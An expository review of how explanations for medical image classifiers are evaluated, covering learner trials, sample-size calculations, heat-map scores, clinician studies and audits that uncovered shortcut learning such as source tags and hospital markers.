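| Group | What learners see during training |
|---|---|
| Labels | The image and its correct diagnosis |
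| Predictions | The same, plus the model's answer and confidence |
| Explanations | The same, plus the model's answer, confidence and explanation |
| Expert annotation | The image, its correct diagnosis and a specialist's own markings or notes |

Michie's criterion uses the difference between the explanations group and the labels group. This difference measures how much everything the model displays, taken together, adds to novices' learning.

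Comparing the predictions group with the labels group shows how much of this comes from the model's answers and confidence values, which can teach learners something even when they already have the correct diagnosis. A melanoma that the model classifies as malignant with 98% confidence may be typical, while 55% confidence suggests a borderline case worth a second look.

Testing whether explanations help novices learn requires comparing an explanations group with a predictions group, because only the explanation differs between them. A placebo group would also be useful. He and colleagues' experiments don't compare explanations with predictions alone. In their first experiment, the AI system gave trainees an outline around the nodule, a probability of malignancy and seven measured features. In a second experiment, with 240 other trainees, one group trained with only the nodule's location and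 the probability. Both experiments compared these groups with trainees who had no AI help. The difference between the two results can't isolate the effect of the seven features, because the learners and the set of scored scans also differed.

The group with expert annotation shows whether the model's explanations teach as well as a specialist who circles the ragged border and writes "irregular" beside it. Even if they teach slightly worse, a medical school might prefer them, since a model can annotate thousands of images cheaply. The group also provides a check on the experiment. If the specialist's notes don't help either, the training may have been too short, or the test too easy, for any explanation to make a visible difference. The 2025 trial by Ai and colleagues included such a group, using short explanations by experts.

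All four groups need to see the correct diagnoses. Without them, the model's predictions would be the only feedback, and the predictions group might do better than the labels group just because the labels group had no feedback. Learners would also have no way to notice when the model was wrong, so they would learn its errors too.

### When an explanation teaches a shortcut

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training images, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever it detected snow or a light background. After seeing explanations that highlighted the snow, almost all the participants identified snow as the feature the classifier was using. They could recognise this as a fault because they knew that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf.

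Someone who had never heard of wolves might have used the same explanation to learn how to recognise one. Medical novices are in a similar position with many features of a scan. Visualisations can reveal shortcut features, as *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes, but a trainee who sees a heat map highlighting a surgeon's ink may conclude that the ink is a sign of cancer, and would learn this error more clearly from a more faithful map.

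A trainee who makes this error can still score well on an ordinary unaided test. Suppose surgeons at one hospital inked 80% of the malignant moles and 10% of the benign ones before photographing them. A trainee who answers "malignant" when she sees ink and "benign" otherwise will be right on 80% of the malignant images and 90% of the benign ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, she scores 85%. On the same kind of test at a hospital where nobody marks moles, she calls every mole benign and scores 50%.

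Researchers can test for the hazard by planting a shortcut, as Adebayo and colleagues did with a hospital's tag on X-rays. They would add a mark to most of the malignant training images, train a classifier on them and confirm that it relies on the mark. One group of novices would then study the marked images with labels and predictions, and another would study them with the explanations as well. For the final test, the researchers would prepare two versions of each new benign image, one with the mark and one without, and show each learner only one version. A score for people then follows the same idea as the one for networks:

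shortcut score = share of marked benign images called malignant − share of unmarked benign images called malignant

The study needs the group without explanations because the marked images could teach the shortcut by themselves. If that group scores 15 points and the group with explanations scores 35, the explanations account for 20 points. Explanations could also have the opposite effect, because drawing attention to the mark might prompt a trainee with some medical knowledge to ask what ink has to do with cancer, and to disregard it. The effect may depend on how advanced the trainees are, so a study should include trainees from more than one year. It should end by telling participants about the planted mark and retesting them, so that future doctors don't leave with a false rule.

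Planted marks can't reveal shortcuts that nobody has thought of, but the test on images from another source offers some protection against those. Scores may fall for everyone if the new images are harder, so researchers should compare how far each group's score falls. Suppose learners with explanations score 78% on images from the original hospital and 70% on images from another, while learners with labels and predictions score 75% and 72%. The group with explanations is 3 points ahead at the original hospital but 2 points behind at the second. A likely reason is that the explanations taught them a shortcut, though they could instead have learned genuine signs of disease that are less common at the second hospital.

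### How many learners a trial needs

The number of learners a trial needs depends on how much their scores vary and how small a gain it has to detect. In the first experiment by He and colleagues, the standard error of the difference between two of the groups, each with 84 people, was 1.2 percentage points, which implies a standard deviation of about 8 points between individual trainees.

Researchers commonly plan for 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting a gain that really exists, with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The standard formula for the number of learners in each group is then

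n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / gain²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a gain of 3 points, n = 2 × 7.84 × 64 / 9, or about 112 learners per group. For a gain of 1.5 points, it is about 446. Halving the gain quadruples the number of learners, because the formula squares the gain.

Measuring the explanation's own contribution therefore takes many more learners than measuring the combined gain. Suppose that predictions and explanations together raise unaided accuracy by 3 points over labels alone, and that each contributes half. A trial with 112 learners per group could detect the whole gain. To detect the explanation's half, researchers would have to compare the explanations group with the predictions group, where the difference is only 1.5 points. That would take 446 learners per group, or 1,784 across all four groups. The two experiments by He and colleagues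 had 576 participants in total. If the explanation contributed only 1 of the 3 points, each group would need about 1,000 learners.

In a smaller trial, with 84 learners per group, a real gain of 1.5 points would reach statistical significance only about 23% of the time, so a negative result would be weak evidence that explanations don't teach. A positive result would overstate that gain, because only an observed difference of about 2.4 points or more would be significant.

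Longer tests can reduce the number of learners a study needs. If a trainee has a 70% chance of being right on each of 30 images, their score will vary by about 8 points from test to test through luck alone, so much of the spread in He and colleagues' scores may be due to the short test. Suppose that luck contributes a standard deviation of 7 points and real differences in skill contribute 4, for a total standard deviation of about 8. With 120 test images, the contribution from luck would fall to 3.5 points and the total to about 5.3. Detecting a gain of 1.5 points would then take about 197 learners per group instead of 446, provided that they could still concentrate late in the longer test.

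## Technical scores, clinicians' opinions and studies without a control group

Most research on explanations of medical images includes no such trials. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2022) examined how 102 works had tested their explanations. Of these, 35% used only computed scores, 8% had physicians judge whether the explanations were plausible, 5% did both, and more than half did neither. In the ultrasound review by Shi and colleagues, only 17 of 387 studies tested their explanations. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, because nearly half of the ultrasound studies used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the model's inputs, and these are often measurements in a table instead of pixels. The number of publications on explainable ultrasound AI in that review rose from 50 in 2024 to 157 in 2025.

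### Overlap with an expert's outline

A widely used score compares a heat map with an outline that an expert has drawn around the lesion. The researchers keep only the parts of the heat map above some threshold, which turns it into a region, and then calculate the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = area inside both regions / area inside at least one of them

The IoU is 0 if the regions don't overlap and 1 if they are identical. If a tumour covers 400 pixels, the heat map marks 600 and the two share 300, the IoU is 300 / (400 + 600 − 300), or about 0.43.

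IoU penalises any difference in size between the heat map and the outline. A heat map of 40 scattered pixels, all inside the same 400-pixel tumour, would score 40/400, or 0.10. Another score, the share of the heat map's total intensity that falls inside the outline, would be 100%. Jin and colleagues calculated both scores for 16 heat-map methods applied to a network that grades gliomas, a type of brain tumour, from MRI scans. No method had an average IoU above 0.08, but the average share of intensity inside the outline ranged from 2% to 43%.

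Scores also vary greatly between studies. Grad-CAM had an IoU of 0.02 on the brain scans, but Nady, Salem and colleagues (2026) report 0.72 for the same method in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*. One reason is that the brain network received four kinds of MRI image at once, and Grad-CAM could draw only one map for all four. The lung score is also questionable because it is averaged over 912 images, half of them from patients without cancer, where there may be no lesion to outline.

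A high overlap shows that a heat map is plausible, but not that it is faithful, because the expert who drew the outline doesn't know what the network computed. If a network relied on a hospital's tag, a faithful map would mark the tag and score 0, while a map that marked the lesion regardless of what the network did would score well. Overlap is also of little use for explaining why a network chose between classes that share a location. A glioma's outline surrounds the tumour whether it is low-grade or high-grade, so even a perfect score wouldn't show what made the network call it high-grade.

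A map's plausibility might still be useful if it dropped when the model was wrong. Jin and colleagues tested this with a version of the intensity score that gives more weight to the MRI images that matter most for the prediction. For 12 of the 16 methods, the scores differed significantly between correct and incorrect predictions. But the scores overlapped so much that a physician looking at one map could not easily have told whether the prediction was correct.

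### Randomizing the model's weights

Another technical check tests whether a heat map depends on what the network has learned. Researchers draw the map for a trained network, replace the network's weights with random numbers and draw the map for the same image again. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned about the disease, so the map should change. If it looks much the same, it probably traces edges or other features of the image itself. In a variant, researchers train a second network on shuffled labels and compare its maps with those of the original network. Shi and colleagues note that an explanation that stays much the same after either change is difficult to attribute to the function the model learned.

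If a map fails this check, an expert could not use it to validate a classifier, because a sound network and a flawed one would produce nearly the same map.

However, a method can pass even if its maps explain nothing, because passing only requires the maps to depend on the weights in some way. For example, a program could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator and then highlight whichever pixels the generator picks. New weights would produce a new pattern, so the program would pass.

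Jin and colleagues ran two checks that come closer to measuring faithfulness. In one, they deleted parts of each scan, starting with those the heat map ranked most important, and compared the classifier's loss of accuracy with the loss from deleting parts in random order. On a scale from −1 to 1, the 16 methods scored between 0.05 and 0.37.

For the other, they built artificial scans for which they knew what information the network used. Each scan contained a synthetic tumour whose shape, round or irregular, indicated its grade. During training, the shape always matched the correct label in the contrast-enhanced images, but only 70% of the time in a second kind of MRI image, called FLAIR. When they then made the two kinds of image contradict each other, the network's prediction matched the shape in the contrast-enhanced image 99% of the time. A faithful heat map should therefore mark only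 the tumour in that image, which would score 1. The best method, guided backpropagation, averaged 0.49. LIME averaged 0.05, and Grad-CAM, again limited to one map for all the images, averaged 0.02.

### What physicians make of heat maps

Jin and colleagues also asked six neurosurgeons how closely the heat maps matched their clinical judgement. Five were residents and one was a fellow, with an average of about three years in the specialty. They saw maps for one scan the model had classified correctly and one it had misclassified. Their ratings agreed very little, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.16 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance). One doctor gave a map 75 out of 100, saying that it highlighted the tumour very well on the FLAIR image but should have prioritised the contrast-enhanced one.

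The doctors' ratings were a poor guide to faithfulness. SmoothGrad received the highest average rating, 0.7 out of 1, but scored 0.03 on the artificial scans. Guided Grad-CAM had the second-best score on the artificial scans, 0.42, but an average rating of 0.1. Across all 16 methods, the correlation between the published ratings and the artificial-scan scores is only about 0.27. This comparison is rough, because the two sets of figures come from different networks and the doctors rated maps for only two scans. Jin and colleagues observed that doctors tended to assume, wrongly for these methods, that the maps were completely faithful, and accepted or rejected the model's suggestion according to how plausible its map looked.

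The same survey asked the doctors when they would be most likely to look at an explanation. Five of the six would do so when they doubted a prediction, and five would do so to verify the AI's decisions. Three wanted to build or calibrate their trust in the system, and two hoped to learn from it. Nobody chose the option of making sure the model was fair and unbiased. These doctors mainly wanted to check individual cases, and none of them thought of using heat maps to look for the hidden faults that make model validation necessary.

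Finzel's idea of validation by recognition depends on experts knowing what a highlighted area shows. Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, with 36 radiologists at a conference and lung-screening scans from 20 patients. They made heat maps by masking small blocks of each scan in turn and recording how much the model's malignancy score changed. The radiologists then described the highlighted areas in the words they would use in a report. They agreed on the main label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", for only 5 of the 41 areas (12%).

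That figure evidently reflects a strict standard, because average agreement was much higher, at about 70% on scans that the model had classified correctly. Average agreement was 50% on the malignant scans that the model had misclassified, although chance could explain the difference. The radiologists agreed almost perfectly only on blood vessels and one area of diaphragm or rib. The study has no comparison with unmarked scans, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation in how radiologists describe what they see.

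The three benign scans that the model had called malignant are more informative. Most of the radiologists who described the highlighted areas in these scans called them nodules too. They also used terms that suggest cancer, such as "lobulated", more often than for benign scans that the model had classified correctly. Highlighting these areas gave the radiologists no reason to overrule the model. Gandomkar and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier studies in which experts only confirmed that a map marked something relevant. That is much easier than saying, unprompted, what a highlighted area is. In one such study, of retinal scans, the experts confirmed nearly 95% of the maps.

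### Small studies of accuracy and confidence

A few studies go beyond opinions and record what experts decide. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), Gallée, Lisson and colleagues showed six radiologists 36 lung nodules, each with a model's malignancy prediction from 1 to 5. For 12 nodules, the radiologists saw only the prediction. For another 12, they also saw scores for attributes such as roundness and margin sharpness, and for the last 12, they saw a typical image for each attribute as well. The model's prediction was wrong for half of the nodules in each set.

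The radiologists were most accurate with both scores and images when the model was right, but least accurate with both when it was wrong. Their confidence in the wrong predictions also tended to rise as the explanations became fuller. One would expect this pattern from over-reliance. Yet five of the six said the attribute scores had helped them judge malignancy.

The study is inconclusive because each kind of display came with different nodules. There were only six wrong predictions per display, so one unusually difficult nodule could lower the radiologists' accuracy on these by up to 17 percentage points. Rotating the nodules among the three displays would have kept differences between nodules from favoring one display, without making the study larger. The correct answers were also averages of other radiologists' ratings, not results from tissue samples.

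Three of the six radiologists in this study agreed that beginners would benefit from the model's explanations, which use the same criteria as radiology training. They also worried that inexperienced readers might rely on the model too much. These are reasonable expectations from people who know the work, but the study did not test whether anyone learned from the explanations.

*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations that highlight the parts of an image that make a model unsure. Five medical experts answered nine questions about images of blood cells. For each question, they saw the model's prediction with an uncertainty score and said how far they agreed. They then saw the explanation and said whether it had raised, lowered or not changed their confidence in the prediction.

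Six of the nine predictions were wrong, which gives 30 responses to wrong predictions. In 12 of them, the experts had agreed with the model before they saw any explanation, even though they had seen the uncertainty score. Wang and colleagues report that the explanations raised confidence in correct predictions and lowered it in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. The results were mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty, which are the most dangerous errors because the uncertainty score can't be used to detect them. Confidence went up in 4 of those 15 responses.

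Every expert saw the cell first without the explanation and then with it, and had to say whether the explanation had made a difference. Asking this directly can lead people to report a change, and a second look at the cell may have changed some experts' minds even without the explanation. The experts reported changes in confidence but did not give a new diagnosis, so the study doesn't show whether they would have made fewer mistakes.

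Having more participants doesn't solve this problem. Metta, Beretta and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, surveyed 156 people, including experts, beginners and people with no relevant training. The explanations were artificial images of skin lesions, some that the model classified the same way as the original image and some that it classified differently. In one task, participants used these images to choose between two diagnoses. They were right 82% of the time overall, and those with a background in medicine or dermatology were right 91% of the time. Metta and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanations help, at least for experts. But nobody did the task without explanations, and doctors would presumably do better than lay people even without them.

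In another task, participants rated their confidence in the model's classification before and after they saw the artificial images. Average confidence rose from about 68% to 77%. It rose most on the one question where the researchers had deliberately shown a wrong classification with matching misleading images. Initial confidence was lowest on that question, so participants had apparently sensed a problem before the images increased their confidence.

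### Reading the same scans twice

In the lung-CT study by Nady and colleagues, three radiologists read 912 images from 24 patients without heat maps and then read them again with Grad-CAM heat maps. Their diagnostic accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, so errors fell from about 30 to about 1 per reader. They also read about 25% faster. Nady and colleagues credit the heat maps with both improvements.

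The radiologists always read without heat maps first, however, so any improvement in the second reading could have come from the heat maps or from seeing the images again. On a second pass, a radiologist may remember a nodule or notice one she missed before. She also knows the software and the task better, which could account for some of the time saved. With 38 images per patient, each radiologist had seen many similar slices from the same lungs by the end of the first pass.

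Let r be the improvement that comes from reading the images again and e the effect of the heat maps. The study measured only their sum:

r + e = 99.9 − 96.7 = 3.2 percentage points

If r were 3.2, the heat maps would have had no effect, and if r were larger, they would have done harm. A study can separate r from e by having half of the radiologists read with heat maps first and without them second. In that group the change is r − e, because the readers gain from repetition but lose the maps. If their accuracy rose by 2 points, r would be (3.2 + 2)/2 = 2.6 and e would be (3.2 − 2)/2 = 0.6, so the heat maps would account for less than a fifth of the 3.2-point improvement.

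This calculation works only if readers don't carry anything over from one reading to the next. A radiologist who starts with heat maps may remember which areas they highlighted, which would make the maps look less useful than they are. Researchers can reduce the problem by leaving several weeks between the readings. They could also add a group that reads twice without heat maps to measure r directly.

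Even a reversed order would not show that the explanation helped, because a heat map may reveal the model's answer. Nady and colleagues report that their network misclassified only 7 of 912 test images. A radiologist who could infer its answers from the maps and copied them would score about 99.2%, whatever she thought of the highlighted regions. To test whether the maps help, a study would have to compare showing them with showing only the model's prediction.

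### Evidence from clinical practice

All six of these studies with clinicians took place outside ordinary clinical work, in surveys, at a conference or with special software and stored images. The setting can change the results. Gallée and colleagues note that their radiologists normally scroll through a scan in three dimensions, adjust its contrast and know the patient's history, but in the study had only a single flat image. The researchers suspect that this made the radiologists less confident and therefore more easily swayed by the model.

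Shi and colleagues list other conditions that stored images can't reproduce, such as time pressure, incomplete scans and competing clinical information. Of the 387 ultrasound studies in their review, 21 reported a prospective design, in which researchers collect new data according to a plan made in advance. That is the closest these counts come to clinical practice, but a prospective study may measure how accurate a model is on new patients without recording whether any clinician looked at an explanation or acted on it. To observe the use of explanations, researchers would have to log how often clinicians open them and how often a diagnosis changes afterwards, and find out which changes were right.

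In ultrasound, the way the operator scans also affects the explanation. The operator chooses the angle and pressure of the probe and which frame to save, and Shi and colleagues warn that a heat map that looks anatomically sensible on one stored frame may change on the next. They suggest comparing heat maps across operators, machines and neighbouring frames before studying their effect on patient care. If an explanation is meant to change what clinicians do at the point of care, they recommend testing it prospectively in the normal workflow, and monitoring the tool if it then enters routine use.

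## Audits and experiments on finding a flawed model

The clinicians in these studies were asked to judge heat maps and single predictions, not whether the classifier as a whole was fit to use. Audits and experiments come closer to that question. In an audit, researchers examine an existing classifier to find out what it relies on. In an experiment, they prepare flawed and sound classifiers and test whether other people can tell them apart. Explanations have helped auditors find serious shortcuts, but they have seldom led participants in experiments to reject a flawed model.

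### A source tag and a blue margin

The best-known audit has nothing to do with medicine. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs with categories such as horse, car and aeroplane. One was a neural network and the other a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model. Both scored very well on the test images. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around him.)

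The team, which included developers of layer-wise relevance propagation, used that method to draw heat maps for both models. On photographs of horses, the neural network's maps marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's maps marked the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a small source tag there, and the tags were distinctive of that category. Lapuschkin and colleagues mention no earlier suspicion of the tag, and they say it had gone unnoticed because people never look through such a collection exhaustively.

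They then tested the idea by editing images. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures made the Fisher vector classifier much less likely to predict "horse" but hardly affected the neural network. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". These edits are much stronger evidence than the heat map because they show directly that the prediction depends on the tag.

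The neural network also had a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so software filled in the margins of the others. For aeroplanes, the filling was mostly a uniform blue, which the network had learned to treat as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected heat maps for all 20 categories by hand without noticing this. They found it only when they had a computer sort the heat maps into groups, and they confirmed it by filling the margins differently, which strongly affected the network's output.

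This failure is as informative as the success with the horses. The people looking at the maps knew the method as well as anyone, and no experimenter had set them a deadline, yet they missed a shortcut they weren't expecting.

### Sorting heat maps into groups

As *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out, heat maps of individual predictions can't show that a model consistently avoids shortcuts. Looking at every map isn't practical when there are thousands. Lapuschkin and colleagues' answer was spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which their preprint breaks down into four steps:

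1. Compute a heat map for every image of interest, such as all the horses.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size and shape, which makes them faster to compare.
3. Group similar maps with a technique called spectral clustering.
4. Decide which groups deserve a closer look.

The third step treats the heat maps as points in a network and joins each pair with a link whose strength depends on how alike the two maps are. A common formula for the strength is

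w(i, j) = exp( −‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ² )

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the two maps written as lists of pixel values, and σ sets how quickly the strength falls as the maps differ more. Identical maps have a strength of 1, and very different ones have a strength near 0.

The computer then gives every map a number f, trying to give similar maps similar numbers. In the simplest version, the cost of an assignment is

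cost = Σ w(i, j) × (fᵢ − fⱼ)²

summed over all pairs, with the numbers scaled so that their squares add up to 1. It finds the cheapest assignment, then the cheapest one that is independent of the first, and so on. The costs of these assignments are called eigenvalues.

Suppose two maps mark a corner and two mark a rider. The connection strength is 0.9 between maps of the same kind and 0.1 between maps of different kinds. Giving all four maps the same number has a penalty of 0. Giving the corner maps one number and the rider maps another has a penalty of 0.4. Any further assignment has to separate two maps that are nearly alike, which raises the penalty to 2.0. The jump from 0.4 to 2.0, called an eigengap, suggests that there are two groups. The same method works for thousands of maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues inferred from a large eigengap that the network was classifying aeroplanes in several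 distinct ways.

SpRAy found four groups of maps for the horse pictures. The maps in one group marked a horse and rider, and those in another marked wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. The maps in the other two groups marked the source tag, one group in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. The tag probably formed two groups because its position in the shrunken map depended on the picture's shape.

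A person still has to look at each group and recognise that something is wrong with it, which may take an expert when the images are medical. SpRAy lets the expert examine a few groups instead of thousands of maps, but it won't reveal every kind of shortcut. According to *Ensuring medical AI safety*, the method works only for well-localised biases. A hospital's tag that always appears in the same corner would suit it well. A colour cast over the whole photograph would have no particular location on the map, so it might not produce a group at all.

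*Software for dataset-wide XAI* recreates the horse analysis to demonstrate tools for exploring heat maps. The recreation is useful for checking the method, but it is easier than the original search because the tag is already known.

### Audits of medical classifiers

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers reported classifiers that accurately detected the disease on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) audited such systems in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* and concluded that they relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. According to *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches*, these shortcuts included left and right markers, other annotations on the image, and the image borders. A radiologist would recognize that none of these is a sign of COVID-19.

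The auditors worked at the University of Washington, in computer science and in a programme that trains medical scientists. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* reports that they used several explanation techniques together with generative adversarial networks, which produce artificial images. The training data gave good reason to suspect a problem before anyone drew a heat map. DeGrave and colleagues describe the way the data had been collected as a nearly ideal scenario for learning shortcuts. If the positive images come from one hospital and the negative ones from another, for example, any difference between the hospitals' markers predicts the diagnosis.

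Tests in new hospitals supported their conclusion, because systems that had looked accurate failed there. A drop in accuracy doesn't identify the cause, however, since patients and equipment also differ between hospitals. The explanations suggested a possible cause. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a model that does well on external data isn't necessarily relying on real signs of disease. It may be using a shortcut that also appears in the second hospital's images.

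Physicians had a larger role in a later audit of five skin-lesion classifiers, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023). A generative model altered images of skin until the classifier's prediction changed, and dermatologists then described the differences in medical terms. The differences included features that dermatologists use themselves, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion, and undesirable ones, such as the colour balance of the photograph and the texture of the surrounding skin.

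Of these three audits, this one is the most relevant to the claim about experts, because dermatologists did the part that needed medical knowledge. It also didn't require anyone to name a suspected feature in advance, since a counterfactual image can change in any respect. But the dermatologists described differences between images rather than deciding whether to approve a classifier, so the audit can't show how many of them would have approved these five classifiers with or without the counterfactual images. A counterfactual image may also change several features at once, so the direct way to confirm that colour balance matters is to alter only the colour balance and run the classifier again.

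Auditors can find some shortcuts without explaining a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examines the training data instead. Each "detective" is a network that responds to one property of an image, such as its sharpness. If it can distinguish COVID-19 X-rays from the others in a data set, a model could use that property as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were both available as shortcuts in the public data set COVIDx. Auditors need to choose which properties to test, but they can include properties like sharpness, which have no outline for a heat map to mark.

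### Five classifiers of dog breeds

Auditors choose which models to examine and usually know a great deal about them. In a 2020 experiment, Adebayo and colleagues gave the auditor's role to 54 people recruited through a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom had some experience of machine learning. The participants imagined they were quality testers at a company selling dog-breed classifiers. For each model, they saw photographs of four breeds at a time, with the predicted breeds and heat maps. They then rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

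One model was sound. The other four conditions each had a defect:

- a network whose top layer had lost its trained weights
- a network trained on randomly assigned breeds
- a sound network applied to breeds it had never been trained on
- a network trained on pictures in which every breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees

The first three defects make a model name the wrong breeds, so participants could and did detect them without explanations. They gave the network trained on random breeds a median rating of only 1 or 2, overwhelmingly because of its predictions. The fourth defect, a shortcut, is the best test of the heat maps. Participants saw this network's predictions for dogs on the same backgrounds as in training, so it could name the breed correctly even if it recognised only the background.

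The researchers tested three kinds of heat map. The gradient method marks the pixels whose brightness would affect the score most if it changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages such maps over many copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a series of images that runs from plain black to the real photograph. The average ratings were:

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
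|---|---|---|---|
| Sound network | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Network relying on backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |
| Difference | 1.53 | 1.79 | −0.24 |

With the first two methods, participants were clearly more willing to recommend the sound network. With Integrated Gradients, they rated the flawed one slightly higher. For every method, most said the flawed network's heat maps didn't highlight what they had expected. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless describe the participants as uncertain, because their ratings varied widely and some still recommended the flawed network. Participants rejected networks with the other defects much more firmly.

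The gradient and SmoothGrad results are the most encouraging in the experiment, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference the heat maps caused, because the pictures had also changed. A tester who sees a beagle in a canyon and a Yorkshire terrier in a bamboo forest may become suspicious without any heat map, and the experiment had no prediction-only group to show how often that happened.

In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues used a network that distinguished birds from dogs, and put every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. All the heat-map methods they tried gave a lot of weight to the background, so missing information doesn't easily explain the failure with Integrated Gradients. They conclude that a method may mark a shortcut without changing people's decisions. They add that their participants may have relied on the predictions because dog breeds are familiar,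 and that people might behave differently in an unfamiliar task.

### Shortcuts that nobody has pointed out

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues argued that published demonstrations of explanations often succeed, while users often struggle, because the demonstrations mostly concern shortcuts that someone already suspected. A person who suspects that a model relies on a hospital's tag can choose an X-ray with the tag, request the heat map for the class that the tag predicts, and check whether the tag is highlighted. Without that suspicion, a user doesn't know which images or which class to look at.

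They first tested this without participants, using their networks that estimate bone age from hand X-rays. They compared heat maps using a similarity score on which 1 means identical, 0.5 to 0.7 means moderately similar, and 0.2 to 0.4 means weakly similar. The ideal heat map for a network that relies on the tag would mark only the tag. Across four methods, the flawed networks' maps of tagged X-rays scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against this ideal, so the tag was easy to see. When the shortcut was a blurred background instead, the scores were between 0.13 and 0.21.

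On tagged X-rays, the heat maps of sound networks also resembled the ideal map for a flawed network, with scores between 0.46 and 0.61. The gradient method's maps scored 0.65 for flawed networks and 0.56 for sound ones. A radiologist who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have only weak evidence that the network relied on it. To test that, she would need to remove the tag and see whether the prediction changed, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horses.

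The 2022 experiment with 200 participants returned to dog breeds and added the prediction-only group that the earlier one lacked. The other groups saw one of three kinds of explanation. One was SmoothGrad. The second was TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user has named and illustrated with example images. The third used influence functions, which show the training images that most affected the model's performance on the image in question. The median recommendations, on the same scale from 1 to 5, were:

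| | Sound, not warned | Flawed, not warned | Sound, warned | Flawed, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among participants warned that the model might rely on spurious signals, only those who also had TCAV rejected the flawed model. Without a warning, no group conclusively rejected it, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for unknown shortcuts.

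That conclusion is fair if the test is whether people reject the model, but the table also contains weak evidence in favour of explanations. Unwarned participants who saw only predictions gave the flawed model a median rating of 4, the same as the sound one. Those with SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the sound model a 4 and the flawed one a 3, and the paper marks their lower ratings of the flawed model as statistically significant. These explanations seem to have made people somewhat better at distinguishing the two models, though not confident enough to reject the flawed one. Influence functions lowered the ratings of both models to 3, which looks like general suspicion. A median on a five-point scale is a coarse measure, and a d′ for each group would have separated better discrimination from general suspicion more clearly.

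In a hospital, a change from 4 to 3 could still be useful if it prompted the evaluator to investigate further, but not if she had to decide immediately and treated a neutral opinion as approval.

TCAV's success with warned participants also fits the distinction between known and unknown shortcuts, because the method can only test concepts that somebody has thought of. Adebayo and colleagues compared the scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints on a hand X-ray, and found no detectable difference between networks that relied on the tag and networks that didn't. A radiologist could study all of those scores and see nothing unusual, because none of them tested for the tag.

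### A signal that people may not see

People might miss a shortcut because the explanation contains no trace of it or because they can't read the trace. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that people often can't read the trace. They object that the similarity scores Adebayo and colleagues reported in 2022 are hard to interpret. For example, on X-rays without a tag, the gradient maps of flawed and sound bone-age networks had a similarity of only 0.37. That is weak similarity on Adebayo and colleagues' own scale, although they thought the user would notice nothing wrong in such maps. Its meaning depends on how much the maps of two sound networks would differ.

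Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human judge with another classifier, here called the detector, which predicts from an explanation whether the explained network relies on a shortcut. The Explainer Divergence Score is the detector's accuracy on networks that were not used to train it, and guessing would score 0.5. The shortcut was a small square, a stripe or random noise over the whole image. For each shortcut, the researchers trained 100 flawed networks and 100 sound ones to recognise simple computer-generated shapes. They trained the detector on explanations from 140 of these networks and tested it on the other 60.

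The detector was right for 72% to 83% of heat maps of flat shapes, depending on the shortcut, and for at least 98% of heat maps of coloured three-dimensional scenes. It did almost as well on scenes that didn't contain the shortcut and belonged to a class unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues say the heat maps of these scenes show no obvious sign that a person could use. Learning the shortcut had apparently changed how the network processed every image, and the detector could pick up the change from the heat maps.

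They also constructed artificial heat maps that behaved exactly as a designer would want, marking the stripe whenever a flawed network would be expected to use it. On unrelated images without a stripe, these maps were identical for flawed and sound networks, so the detector could only guess. With the real heat maps of flat shapes, it did better than chance on such images, reaching 69% when the flaw was the stripe, which means the real maps contained information that nobody had designed them to show.

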